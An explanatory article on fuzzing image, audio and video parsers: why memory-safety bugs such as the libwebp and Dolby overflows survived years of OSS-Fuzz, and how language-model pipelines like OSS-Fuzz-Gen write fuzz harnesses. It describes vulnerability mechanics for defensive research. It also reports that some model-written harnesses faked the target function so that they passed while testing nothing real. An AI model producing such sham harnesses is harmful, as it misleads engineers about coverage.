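# AI-written fuzzing harnesses and old bugs in media parsers

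## Media parsers, fuzzing and the two meanings of harness

Fuzzing tests software by having one program, the fuzzer, feed another huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. A library has no window or command line for a fuzzer to use, so someone first has to write a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one of the library's functions. This program is called a fuzz harness, or sometimes a fuzz target or fuzz driver. For most of fuzzing's history, people wrote harnesses by hand. Language models now write them too, and their harnesses have exposed old bugs in C libraries that decode images, audio and video, including libraries that engineers had fuzzed for years.

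### Files from strangers

A media file mixes compressed pictures or sound with numbers that describe them, such as the width of the image, the count of audio channels, or the length of the next block. A media parser reads the file and turns it back into something a device can display or play. In video libraries, a demuxer usually separates a file or stream into its tracks, and a decoder turns each track's compressed data into pictures or sound. Both repeatedly read a number chosen by whoever made the file, set aside a stretch of memory (a buffer) to match, and copy data into it.

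Many parsers run before the user opens anything. Samuel Groß, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, examined popular messenger apps on Apple devices and found code that decoded an incoming image just to draw a thumbnail for the notification. Apple's image framework, ImageIO, identifies the format from the first bytes of the data and calls the matching parser, so the sender of a message could choose which parser ran on the recipient's phone. ImageIO accepted around 25 formats, including obscure ones such as texture files for 3D graphics.

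In Google Messages, the phone now automatically decodes incoming audio attachments to transcribe them, which puts its audio decoders within reach of anyone who can send a message (Project Zero, 2026). Security researchers call this a zero-click attack surface. In the last post of the same series, Project Zero (2026) noted that transcription can use every decoder on the device, including Dolby's, although Android phones have no encoder for Dolby's formats and ordinary messages rarely contain them.

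Most of this code is in C or C++, which give a programmer speed and direct control of memory. C does not record where a buffer ends or stop a program from writing the 101st byte of a 100-byte buffer. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter*, describe C and C++ as trading safety for low-level memory control. They cite an earlier analysis of C and C++ projects in which about 40% of the vulnerabilities concerned memory. Those vulnerabilities had an average severity score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the others.

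### Memory-safety bugs

A memory-safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Four kinds come up again and again.

In an out-of-bounds read, a program reads past the end of a buffer, typically because it used a length from the file without checking it against the amount of data present. The program may then crash or expose the contents of adjacent memory. Groß's fuzzing found such a bug in how ImageIO handles DDS images (a texture format) with invalid size values.

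An out-of-bounds write has the same sort of cause but worse effects. The program overwrites its own neighbouring data, and an attacker who controls the bytes written can sometimes take over the program. Groß found that the decoder for PVR, another texture format, wrote one row of pixels too many, possibly because of an off-by-one error.

An integer overflow is an arithmetic error that can cause a memory error. Computers store integers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit wraps around to a smaller number. An image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high, at one byte per pixel, needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. A parser that does this multiplication in 32 bits gets 65,536, allocates a buffer of that size, and starts copying more than four billion bytes into it.

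The Dolby decoder had a bug of this type, which has the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-54957. According to Project Zero, the decoder read a payload length from the audio stream and rounded the size up to a multiple of eight without checking whether the rounding had overflowed. This made the buffer too short, but the copying loop still used the original length. Pixel phones got the fix in January 2026. The bug did much less harm on Macs and iPhones because their build used a compiler option that adds the bounds checks C leaves out, which block the out-of-bounds write.

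A use-after-free bug occurs when one part of a program releases a piece of memory while another part still holds its address and keeps using it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an account of finding bugs with Anthropic's models, describes an example from outside media parsing. The bug had been in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language that transforms XML documents, for 20 years. A lookup function could call itself, and the inner call could make a table move to new storage. The outer call then kept using a pointer to the old storage, which the program had already freed.

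### A fuzzing run, step by step

A fuzzing run first needs a harness. In LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, the harness is one function that receives an array of bytes and passes them to the library. For a video decoder, the function would create a decoder, give it the bytes, retrieve pictures until none are left, and release everything. Under LLVM's guidelines, the function must handle any input, including empty or enormous ones, and must never end the process itself. It should also be fast and as deterministic as possible. Narrow harnesses usually work better, and ideally each file format has its own.

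*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes the harness as a bridge between fuzzer and program that must also set up any state the code needs and clean up afterwards. Setup and cleanup are easy to get wrong. A harness that skips a required call or releases the same object twice can crash a sound library. Such a false crash doesn't show what a malicious file could do.

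The fuzzer also needs a corpus, a set of sample inputs that it starts from and adds to. For a graphics library, that might be a few dozen small PNG, JPEG and GIF files. Good samples save a lot of work because real files contain headers, fixed values and compression trees that would be difficult or impossible for a fuzzer to build from coverage information alone, as Jurczyk (2016) points out in *Effective File Format Fuzzing*. Groß started from about 700 images for ImageIO. For OpenEXR, an open-source image library that ImageIO includes, about 80 were enough.

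The fuzzer then takes a file from the corpus and mutates it by flipping bits, adding or subtracting small amounts, putting in boundary values such as the largest number a field can hold, or deleting or inserting a block. It runs the harness on the result and repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

Many memory errors are hard to detect because they have no visible effect. A program that reads one byte too many usually carries on. Engineers therefore compile the library with a sanitizer, most often AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses, stops the program at the first illegal one and reports where it happened. The fuzzer saves the input that caused each crash so that a developer can replay it. On a large system, one bug may produce thousands of crashing files. ClusterFuzz, Google's software for running fuzzers on many machines, groups duplicates using a signature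 computed from each crash's stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to it). ClusterFuzz's *Glossary* lists the crash types that the system uses to determine severity, such as heap buffer overflow and use after free.

Groß's ImageIO run took several weeks on one Mac Mini and produced six reports. His OpenEXR run used roughly 500 processor cores for about two weeks and found eight probably distinct vulnerabilities. Apple and the OpenEXR maintainers have fixed the bugs from both runs.

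### Random, coverage-guided and format-aware fuzzing

Fuzzers differ mainly in how they choose the next input. The oldest ones choose blindly, at random. Miller and colleagues built the first, FUZZ, in the early 1990s to see how UNIX tools handled random input, according to *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017). Blind fuzzing does badly on media files because nearly every random string fails the parser's first check and never reaches the code behind it.

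Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback based on coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of inputs has executed. The compiler inserts a few instructions at each branch so that the fuzzer can detect which branches an input reached. The fuzzer adds any input that reached a new branch to the corpus, as a starting point for further mutations, and discards the rest.

Suppose a parser accepts a file only if it begins with one particular four-byte value. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values (256⁴), so a blind fuzzer making 1,000 tries a second needs about 50 days to try them all. If the parser checks the bytes one after another, with a branch after each, a coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one at a time. When the first byte is right, the program executes a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that input, and only the other three bytes remain. Trying 256 values for each byte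 in turn takes at most 1,024 tries, or about a second.

Real fuzzers do somewhat worse because they mutate at random positions. Böhme and colleagues analyze a program that crashes only on the word "bad!". At each step, the fuzzer has a one in four chance of changing the right character and a one in 256 chance of giving it the right value, so it needs 1,024 tries per character on average and about 4,000 in total. That assumes it divides its tries efficiently among inputs. If it makes 65,536 tries on every input it keeps, as in their model of the popular fuzzer AFL, the total is about 262,000, or a little over four minutes.

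Michal Zalewski, who developed AFL, showed the same effect on a real parser in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a JPEG decoder and a text file containing the word "hello". AFL soon found a first byte that led the decoder down a slightly different path, then found the second byte of the JPEG header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million executions, it had produced a valid image, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

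The trick works only if the fuzzer can detect a partial match. Compilers commonly turn a four-byte comparison into a single instruction that gives only a match or no match, so the fuzzer can't tell three correct bytes from none. Brute force can still find a four-byte value, since 500 cores would try all 4.3 billion possibilities in about two and a half hours. An eight-byte value would take the same cores over a million years. The PNG signature is eight bytes long, so Zalewski had good reason to expect AFL to have less luck generating PNG files from nothing.

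There are several ways round this. The 2016 announcement *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* describes rewriting comparisons at compile time so that AFL can find the constant by itself. Aschermann (2019) presented a method that records the values a program compares while it runs and tries putting them into the input. LibFuzzer has a similar feature, and it also accepts a dictionary of byte sequences to insert. Another option is to start fuzzing from a real PNG.

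A format-aware fuzzer works from a description of the file format, so it can write the right signature, lengths that match the data and valid checksums, and then put faults into chosen fields. Nearly every file it generates passes the parser's opening checks. However, writing a description for each format takes work, and the fuzzer will rarely produce a structure that the description leaves out. Many projects use coverage feedback to steer a format-aware fuzzer.

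### OSS-Fuzz

Much of the fuzzing of open-source media libraries happens on OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. Shirai and colleagues describe how it works. A project's developers write the fuzz harnesses and supply build instructions. OSS-Fuzz then compiles the project, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes it continuously. Nearly all projects use libFuzzer, either alone or alongside other fuzzers. When an input causes a crash, the system files a report, which stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. OSS-Fuzz also produces daily coverage reports.

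In the first months of OSS-Fuzz, Google counted 17 potential vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, the open-source library behind a large share of the world's video software. The service was fuzzing 1,311 projects in September 2025, and Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page lists a total of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025. Because OSS-Fuzz has found so many bugs, one that survives in a library it has fuzzed for years attracts attention. But a fuzzer can only reach code that some harness leads to, so even years of fuzzing may leave parts of a library untested.

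### Fuzz harness and scaffold

People who build systems around language models use "harness" for something else. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom* (2026) describes the newest bug-finding systems as a model "wrapped in a harness of tools, context, and an iterative loop". This kind of harness is less ambiguously called a "scaffold". It is the software that gives a model its task, lets it read files and run programs, returns the results to it and checks what it reports. Mozilla uses "harness" in this sense when it writes that it built its own on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure, as does Cloudflare in the title of *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026).

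The two kinds of harness are easy to confuse partly because a model working in a scaffold that includes a compiler and a fuzzer may write fuzz harnesses as one step of its work. Niels Provos uses both senses of the word, each correct in its own field, in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He credits his results to the "orchestration harness" around commercial models, which is a scaffold, and a few paragraphs later recommends "lightweight harnesses, such as single-function fuzzing", which are small test programs.

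Public claims often don't specify which kind of harness they mean. The training company SANS, arguing that bug-finding does not depend on "one magic model", cites researchers who used a mid-tier model and a "multi-agent harness" to find ten unknown bugs in Chrome. Here "harness" means the scaffold that divided the work among several copies of a model, though a fuzzing engineer could easily take it to mean better entry points into Chrome's code. The two kinds of harness need different evidence. To measure what a new fuzz harness adds, one can run the same fuzzer with the old harness and the new one and compare coverage and crashes, with no model involved after the harness is written. Measuring a scaffold means running the same model with and without it, on the same code.

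## Why bugs survive years of fuzzing

Years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz should have removed the easy bugs from a media library only if the fuzzers reached the faulty code with data that makes it fail. The fuzzing must also have kept working the whole time and included all the code that runs when a user opens a file. Engineers are often surprised when someone finds a serious bug in a popular library, because they expect the easy bugs to be gone after years of fuzzing.

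If a harness covers a piece of old code and ordinary mutation can trigger a bug there, the bug probably won't last long. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of the projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5%, and it then stayed around 2%. Nearly all projects get one session a day, so most of the early burst is over within a month. Many of the later finds are also new bugs. Zhu and Böhme (2021), whom Shirai and colleagues cite, found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of them.

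A library can be called "fuzzed" after very little fuzzing. ImageMagick and its offshoot GraphicsMagick, two libraries for manipulating images, were reputed to be well fuzzed and audited. The security researcher Hanno Böck had written that ImageMagick had no trivial fuzzing bugs left. Two engineers then added ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and GraphicsMagick in February 2018. Gaynor reports in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that OSS-Fuzz was finding security bugs within hours of each addition, and that the total for the two libraries passed 425.

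Gaynor credits several changes, including a separate harness for each decoder, of which each library has more than 100. The others are the computing power (roughly 30 processor cores per harness), the daily rebuilds, and MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of uninitialized memory. Most earlier fuzzing had used only AddressSanitizer, which misses these bugs. Nobody tested the changes separately, so there is no way to tell how many of the 425 are due to each.

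### How much of the code fuzzers reach

Google said in 2023 that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of an open-source project's code on average (SecurityWeek, *Google Brings AI Magic to Fuzz Testing With Eye-Opening Results*).

Newer figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that the gap has closed. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) found that only around a third of its C and C++ projects got above 50% coverage, although Google pays rewards for harnesses that do. It also gives figures from Fuzz Introspector, which compares the code a harness has reached with the code that source analysis suggests it could reach. At the end of July 2025, 1,665 of 1,957 harnesses (85%) were below 30% of that potential. Such analyses can overestimate how much is reachable, so the harnesses may be closer to their potential than these figures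 suggest.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) examined 337 code changes in the histories of 12 projects. The harnesses available when each change was made reached about 32% of its lines on average, mainly because developers hadn't written suitable ones. The projects' current harnesses typically reached almost all the lines in the same changes. So old code can be fuzzed much better today than it was for most of its life, at least in projects whose developers keep improving their harnesses.

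Coverage percentages also depend on which code is counted. Görz and colleagues describe a 255-line project whose coverage report began to include two outside libraries totaling 42,000 lines. Its reported coverage fell by 93%, though the fuzzing of the project's own code had not changed.

Fuzzing can also get worse without anyone noticing. For about a year from the end of 2022, fuzzing of curl, a download tool, was largely ineffective because one of its dependencies, OpenSSL, no longer compiled in the fuzzing setup. Some of curl's harnesses still built, so OSS-Fuzz didn't report a failure. Developers of Little-CMS, a colour management library, simplified a harness in late 2022 and lost coverage. Shirai and colleagues cite the encryption library mbedtls, where the fuzzers executed a nearly constant number of lines while the codebase grew.

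These are exceptions. Görz and colleagues expected harnesses to decay as the code around them changed, but on average coverage stayed nearly the same, even when nobody had updated the harness. However, a stable harness that reached a fifth of the library in its first year will still reach about a fifth several years later.

### Code that no harness calls

GStreamer is the multimedia framework behind the GNOME desktop. Ubuntu uses it to play media files and to make thumbnails when a user merely opens a folder. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when Antonio Morales, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, reported 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. As he explains in GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had two active harnesses, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and about 19% coverage, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2.

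The 29 bugs Morales lists in GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* are ordinary kinds of failure. Twelve are out-of-bounds reads, and eight are out-of-bounds writes or stack-buffer overflows (overruns of a buffer in the memory a function uses while it runs). Seven are null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that was never set. Most of the bugs were in the code for two very common formats, MP4 and MKV. Morales examined only the "Base" and "Good" plugin sets that Ubuntu installs by default, which are part of a framework with more than 300 modules.

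Running a fuzzer for longer doesn't make up for a missing harness. Morales thinks part of the problem is that developers who aren't security experts treat enrolment in OSS-Fuzz as a formality and then feel "protected by Google". Some projects don't even compile on OSS-Fuzz, so they aren't fuzzed at all.

The same thing happened in FreeType, the font library, with more serious consequences. Engineers had fuzzed it heavily in the years before attackers exploited a heap overflow in its code for PNG images embedded in fonts. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* argues that fuzzing would have found this bug if the harnesses had kept up with how programs used the library.

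*FuzzAgent* (2026), a system in which language models write and improve harnesses, covered 45.1% more branches than OSS-Fuzz's own harnesses across 20 libraries. Better inputs and longer runs can also raise coverage, so missing harnesses may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that the right harnesses could have reached a good deal of code that OSS-Fuzz's missed.

### Inputs that fail an early check

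Sometimes a harness calls the right parser, but the parser rejects nearly every input, as can happen with MP4. An MP4 file consists of nested "boxes", each beginning with its total size and a four-character type. A box for the whole movie contains a box for each track, which contains further boxes with the details.

Suppose a fuzzer inserts ten bytes into a box that sits inside a track box, inside the movie box. The size fields of all three boxes are now wrong, and the fuzzer doesn't correct them because it has no information about this structure. It can flip bits without changing any lengths, but then the arrangement of boxes stays more or less the same. Real media files are also often megabytes long, which slows every run.

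For GStreamer, Morales wrote a program that generates MP4 files from scratch. It builds random trees and gives each node a box type that GStreamer's parser recognizes. It then adds a little filler data, which the fuzzer can later overwrite without changing any lengths, and computes the box sizes from the innermost outwards. He made about 4 million of these small files as a starting corpus, and did the same for MKV. According to GitHub, this turned up some of the most interesting bugs, which the fuzzer had missed until then. The write-up doesn't say how many of the 29 bugs needed the generator and how many needed only a harness that nobody had written before.

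Checksums cause a similar problem. A parser that rejects any file whose checksum doesn't match its data will reject almost every mutated file. A fuzzing setup can then report excellent coverage while doing almost nothing. Görz and colleagues describe a hypothetical starting corpus that executes 80% of a project by itself, while an integrity check stops the fuzzer from creating a single new accepted input. The report would show 80% coverage, practically all of it from ordinary, well-formed files. Fuzz Introspector now also shows the corpus size, because a tiny corpus is a sign that this may be happening.

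Fuzzing often stalls because of the harness rather than the fuzzer. Gao and colleagues, in a study that Shirai and colleagues summarize, attributed 61.7% of "fuzz blockers" (the causes that stop coverage from growing) to the design of the harness. A harness can turn off a checksum test or supply a valid header itself. Whether it should do so depends on whether an attacker could supply the same data to the real program, and an attacker can usually compute a checksum.

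### Code that runs in the wrong state

Coverage shows that a line ran, but not what values it ran with. *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* (Borgolte, 2026) gives the example of a loop that copies the input into a 10-byte buffer. A 9-byte input and an 11-byte input execute the same lines, but only the 11-byte input overruns the buffer.

A fuzzer would soon find a bug that only needs a longer input, but it has far less chance when the bug depends on one particular value. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that a fuzzer had fully covered and executed 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by a quantity that becomes zero when one field in the request has one specific value. If the field is 32 bits wide, the fuzzer has to guess all four bytes at once, because a nearly correct value doesn't reach a new branch.

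Two inputs can also execute the same branches in different orders and leave the program's memory in quite different states. A coverage-guided fuzzer normally keeps the first input and discards the second, although the second might have been a step towards a bug. Borgolte says modern fuzzers stop gaining coverage after about 48 hours, partly for this reason.

Weiß, Holl and Borgolte (2026) tested a remedy in *StorFuzz*. Their fuzzer also tracks the values a program writes to memory and keeps inputs that produce new ones. Starting from corpora that months of OSS-Fuzz work had already saturated, it found 50 new bugs in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including the video player VLC. Some were 14 years old. In one case OSS-Fuzz had executed the same code but had never reached the state that triggers the bug. The extra variety of inputs also improved ordinary code coverage, which was higher than that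 of the leading fuzzer LibAFL on 11 of 23 benchmarks and equal on the rest.

Sometimes a harness keeps the fuzzer from reaching a bug. In late 2023, Nick Galloway, a security engineer at Google, found an integer overflow in dav1d, a widely used decoder for AV1 video. When dav1d decodes with several threads, it computes where each tile of the picture starts in its working memory. For very large frames, the result didn't fit in a signed 32-bit number, and the decoder then wrote outside its buffer. OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing dav1d, including with a multithreaded harness, but the harness rejected frames larger than 4096 × 4096 pixels. By default, dav1d had no such limit on 64-bit machines. When Galloway removed the harness's limit and turned on a check for integer errors, the bug appeared. Galloway (2024) explains that the limit was sensible because OSS-Fuzz allows only 2.5 GB of memory. Version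 1.4.0 of dav1d fixed the bug.

Time limits have the same effect. To keep up their speed, fuzzers typically stop running each input after a fraction of a second. Kevin Backhouse, a colleague of Morales at GitHub, found a bug in the PDF library Poppler in which a 32-bit counter of references to an object can wrap round to zero, causing the program to free memory that is still in use. His demonstration took 12 hours to run, which also makes the bug unattractive to attackers. But GitHub notes that plenty of bugs take just a few seconds to trigger, which is still longer than most fuzzers allow.

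#### The libwebp bug

The best-studied example is a bug in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. Apple's security team reported it to Google in September 2023, when attackers were already exploiting it. *Issue 376 in webp* (2018), a request to add libwebp to OSS-Fuzz, was filed five and a half years earlier.

Lossless WebP compression uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values longer ones. To reverse it, libwebp builds a group of five lookup tables from data in the file and writes them one after another into a buffer. The developers had sized the buffer to hold the largest valid tables, but the function that built each table wrote it before it had finished checking that it was valid. If the earlier tables had nearly filled the buffer, a particular kind of invalid table could run past the end before the decoder rejected it. According to Chromium's *Fix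 OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable*, the repaired function writes a table only after its data has passed the check.

Fuzzing missed this bug for reasons other than the harness. Isosceles found from OSS-Fuzz's coverage reports that fuzzers had exercised the lossless code extensively. In Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, an engineer commented that Firefox's existing harness detected the crash when given the malicious file, though it had never found such a file by itself.

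The security firm SRLabs then tried to find the bug by fuzzing the version of libwebp from just before the fix. The lead developer of AFL++, the successor to AFL, ran the experiment and set it up to favor the fuzzer. He used a program that he knew could trigger the crash and collected coverage only from functions on the way to it. He also ran many copies of AFL++ with different settings, including some that track the order of execution and some that help with difficult comparisons. After three days there was no crash. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* had originally reported a success, but a partly corrupted file had accidentally ended up in the starting corpus. Even with an input that already contained two thirds of the special tables, the fuzzer needed about 40 more hours.

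The arithmetic is stronger evidence than the three-day run, which was short. SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer had to guess about 20 bytes with no feedback along the way. Twenty bytes have 256²⁰ possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Many different inputs trigger the bug, so the fuzzer doesn't have to try every value. But even if a trillion of them worked, a fuzzer making a billion tries a second would need around 5 × 10¹⁹ years.

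After the fix, Google added a harness specifically for the Huffman code. Isosceles ran it for a while and, as expected, it didn't find the old bug either. The author reasonably suspects that whoever discovered the bug did so by reading the code, since a persistent reader could notice the missing bounds check.

### Dependencies and encoders

Opening a file usually involves more than one library. Poppler, the PDF library on many Linux desktops, has 16 fuzzing harnesses and around 60% coverage, but it relies on other libraries for fonts, graphics and images. GitHub infers from their low reported coverage that OSS-Fuzz compiled them without the instructions that record branches. A fuzzer can still run code compiled this way, but it can't detect when an input reaches a new branch there, so it doesn't keep inputs for getting further into that code.

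The document viewer Evince uses Poppler to open PDFs and a separate library, DjVuLibre, to open DjVu files, a format for scanned documents that was popular around 2000. Poppler's OSS-Fuzz build didn't include DjVuLibre, so it couldn't reach an out-of-bounds write in that library. While unpacking a scanned page, DjVuLibre wrote the lengths of black and white runs into a buffer without checking that there was still room. Evince recognizes a DjVu file by its contents, so an attacker could give the file a name ending in .pdf. Morales found the bug by fuzzing, and DjVuLibre's maintainers released a fix less than two days after hearing of it, according to Backhouse.

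Code that writes files is fuzzed less than code that reads them. Exiv2, which reads and edits photo metadata, enrolled in OSS-Fuzz after security work in 2021. OSS-Fuzz has since found several vulnerabilities in it, but more than three years later other researchers were still reporting new ones. GitHub attributes these later finds to people's habit of fuzzing decoders and neglecting encoders.

Focusing on decoders makes some sense, because a stranger's file always goes through a decoder first. But a website that resizes uploaded photos or a program that converts videos then passes data derived from the file to an encoder. The encoder may make assumptions that only hold for ordinary pictures, as happened in the GIF-writing library CGIF. Morales aims for over 90% coverage, which he says requires fuzzing the encoders as well.

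### How old is an old bug?

Reports of old bugs often give an age, which can refer to different things, including the age of the format. DjVu dates from the late 1990s, but a bug in DjVuLibre may be newer, since developers can rewrite a parser at any time.

Another measure is the age of the faulty code, which can usually be found in the project's version history. Weiß and colleagues' figure of 14 years is this age. It doesn't measure how long the bug survived fuzzing. One of their VLC bugs dates from 2011, but Borgolte puts VLC's time on OSS-Fuzz at a little over four years. The bug therefore escaped OSS-Fuzz for about four years, and VLC wasn't on OSS-Fuzz for the decade before that.

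The third is the time since the fault became dangerous. A mistake can sit harmlessly in a program until someone changes the code around it, as with a fault in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder that dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010. Fuzzers may have had little chance of finding such a fault while it was harmless, because there was no illegal memory access for AddressSanitizer to detect. A fault can also become dangerous when another program starts using the library. Apple's ImageIO had only recently begun to read WebP files when the libwebp bug came to light, so the bug was older than the danger to iPhone users.

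## How language models write fuzz harnesses

Many old bugs survive because no harness calls the faulty code, or because the existing harness calls it in only one way. More harnesses would help, but writing one takes someone who understands the library. The harness has to turn raw bytes into proper arguments and call the library's functions in a meaningful order, as *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) sets out.

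In August 2023, Google announced that its OSS-Fuzz team had started using language models to write fuzz harnesses (Google, 2023). Google's system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, is the best-documented of its kind, and other researchers have since used it as a baseline.

### From a poorly covered function to a crash report

Google (2024) splits a developer's work into five steps: drafting a harness, fixing compilation errors, running the harness briefly to correct obvious mistakes, running it for longer and finding the cause of any crash, and fixing the vulnerability.

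In August 2023 the model handled the first two steps. Google (2024) released the software as open source in January 2024, and by that November it covered the first four. The fifth was added in July 2026, when OSS-Fuzz began attaching patches to its reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. According to Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, the patches are written by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, and Google engineers review each one while the feature is in beta.

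OSS-Fuzz-Gen first has to choose a function to fuzz. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the first published description of how the system does this. OSS-Fuzz-Gen looks for functions with little or no coverage, which often lie deep inside a library. This suits projects that already have harnesses for their public functions but still have low coverage. One of its selection rules favors functions that lead to a lot of other code.

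Internal functions are harder to call correctly because they often rely on data that the rest of the library has prepared. For example, `crxDecodePlane` in LibRaw, a library that decodes raw camera files, takes a pointer to a finished image record and uses it without checking it. A harness that passes random bytes instead will crash, even if no photo could cause that crash. In Google's tests, the system marked about 70% of its crashes as false positives.

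The model needs context to write a harness. In 2023 the prompt contained a few fixed examples and the compiler's errors. Google later indexed the projects on OSS-Fuzz so that the prompt could include the relevant function and type definitions, code that calls the function, and existing unit tests. The model made up missing details less often when it had more of this context.

One AI agent then writes a first draft of the harness. A harness for a video encoder, for example, has to turn the fuzzer's bytes into a frame size and a pixel format and allocate memory to match. *FuzzAgent* includes a model-written harness for libaom, an AV1 video library, that lets the fuzzer choose between two pixel formats but always allocates only enough memory for the smaller one.

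If the draft doesn't compile, the system sends the errors back to the model to fix. Once it compiles, the system runs it, and further agents examine the results. One reads the coverage report and suggests how to reach more code. Another uses a debugger to decide whether the library or the harness caused a crash, and a third revises the harness accordingly. The cycle ends when coverage stops growing, or when the system finds a genuine bug or reaches a fixed limit. In the tests by Amusuo and colleagues, the system made ten attempts at each of 1,555 functions, with up to five cycles per attempt and five minutes per run. A harness cost less than a dollar in model fees.

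Only the four agents use the model, and they take up 712 lines of code and 345 lines of prompts in a system of about 25,000 lines. Most of the rest builds projects, runs fuzzers, measures coverage and produces reports.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

In an experiment at the end of January 2024, Google tried to generate harnesses for over 1,300 functions from 297 projects. The harnesses added coverage in 160 C and C++ projects, but for many others the system couldn't produce a working harness. By November 2024, 272 projects had gained coverage, and the new harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines. They had also found 26 new vulnerabilities, about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines, in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

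The most important find was CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds memory access in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. The bug had probably been there for two decades, and Google says the existing harnesses couldn't have found it.

Another bug was in cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format. The model's harness found it even though a person had already written a harness for the same function. Google's explanation is that different flags and settings can make the same lines behave differently. So a second harness for a function can be worth having, even if it covers few new lines.

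Google's largest coverage increase was about 7,000%, from 77 lines to 5,434. A table in Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation* shows that this was for oneDNN, a library for neural networks, and that the existing harnesses had compiled only 210 lines of it. The percentage is so large mostly because those harnesses included so little of the library.

The gains in media libraries are more informative. For openh264, a video codec, the existing harnesses covered 11,470 of 19,123 lines, and the generated ones added 5,751. For astc-encoder, which compresses textures for 3D graphics, the existing harnesses covered 981 of 2,940 lines, and the generated ones added 1,745.

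By October 2025 the project had listed 30 bugs, seven of them without naming the affected software. Of the other 23, two are in PJSIP, a library for internet calls, and five are in media libraries, with four in GPAC (a multimedia framework) and one in Exiv2. All five media bugs are out-of-bounds accesses, and four of them are only reads. The list doesn't include their ages or whether a malicious file could trigger them, so it is weak evidence about the danger to someone opening a video.

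Amusuo and colleagues, who include members of Google's team, described OSS-Fuzz-Gen in October 2025 as still under development. Outsiders have had mixed success with the public version. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports that several attempts to use it as a baseline for Java, which it officially supports, produced no working harnesses, mainly because OSS-Fuzz-Gen failed to parse the model's output.

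### Where such pipelines fail

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (December 2025) compares OSS-Fuzz-Gen with two other systems, LLM4FDG and Sherpa, on 85 functions from 29 C projects. A harness succeeds if it calls the target function, compiles, runs for 60 seconds without crashing, increases coverage and passes a check that it uses the function properly. Each function gets three attempts.

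The 60-second rule is a sensible way to remove broken harnesses, but it would also reject a correct harness that hits a genuine bug in its first minute. This matters most for code that nobody has fuzzed before, where bugs may be easy to reach.

The study tested what kind of context helps most. Given only the function's declaration, four models succeeded on 42 to 50 of the 85 functions. Adding the header file and examples of code that calls the function raised this to 57 to 67. The function's own source code helped much less than the examples, which show how to prepare the arguments and in what order to make the calls.

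When a model lacked the right information, it sometimes made it up. In a harness for BIND, a widely used DNS server, the model didn't have the name of the library function that sets up a buffer, so it wrote a fake one. Some harnesses contained a fake version of the target function itself. Such a harness can compile and run without trouble while the fuzzer tests the model's code instead of the library's. Without a check for this, 24 of the 61 passing harnesses from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, contained fake definitions. More context made fakes less common for most of the models but didn't eliminate them.

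The build can also fail when the harness is correct. Each OSS-Fuzz project has a build script that suits its existing harnesses, and the script may leave out a header or library that a new harness needs. The pipeline then sends the error to the model as if the harness were at fault, and the model changes code that was already correct.

The researchers built HarnessAgent, which addresses each of these problems. It gives the model tools to look up definitions and uses of any function, rejects harnesses that define their own version of the target, and sorts build errors by cause before asking for a repair. They tested it on 243 other functions, one per project, using GPT-5 mini. HarnessAgent succeeded within three attempts on 88% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions, compared with 69% and 64% for LLM4FDG and 55% and 54% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. A model that received only error messages,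 with no look-up tools or other context, did about as well as OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

Sherpa, which leaves most of the planning to a coding agent, succeeded on only 18% and 25%. It often failed to repair build errors, and it sometimes wrote a new harness but kept using the old one. The study concludes that a fixed sequence of steps works better than letting the model manage the process. However, GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a stronger one might need less guidance.

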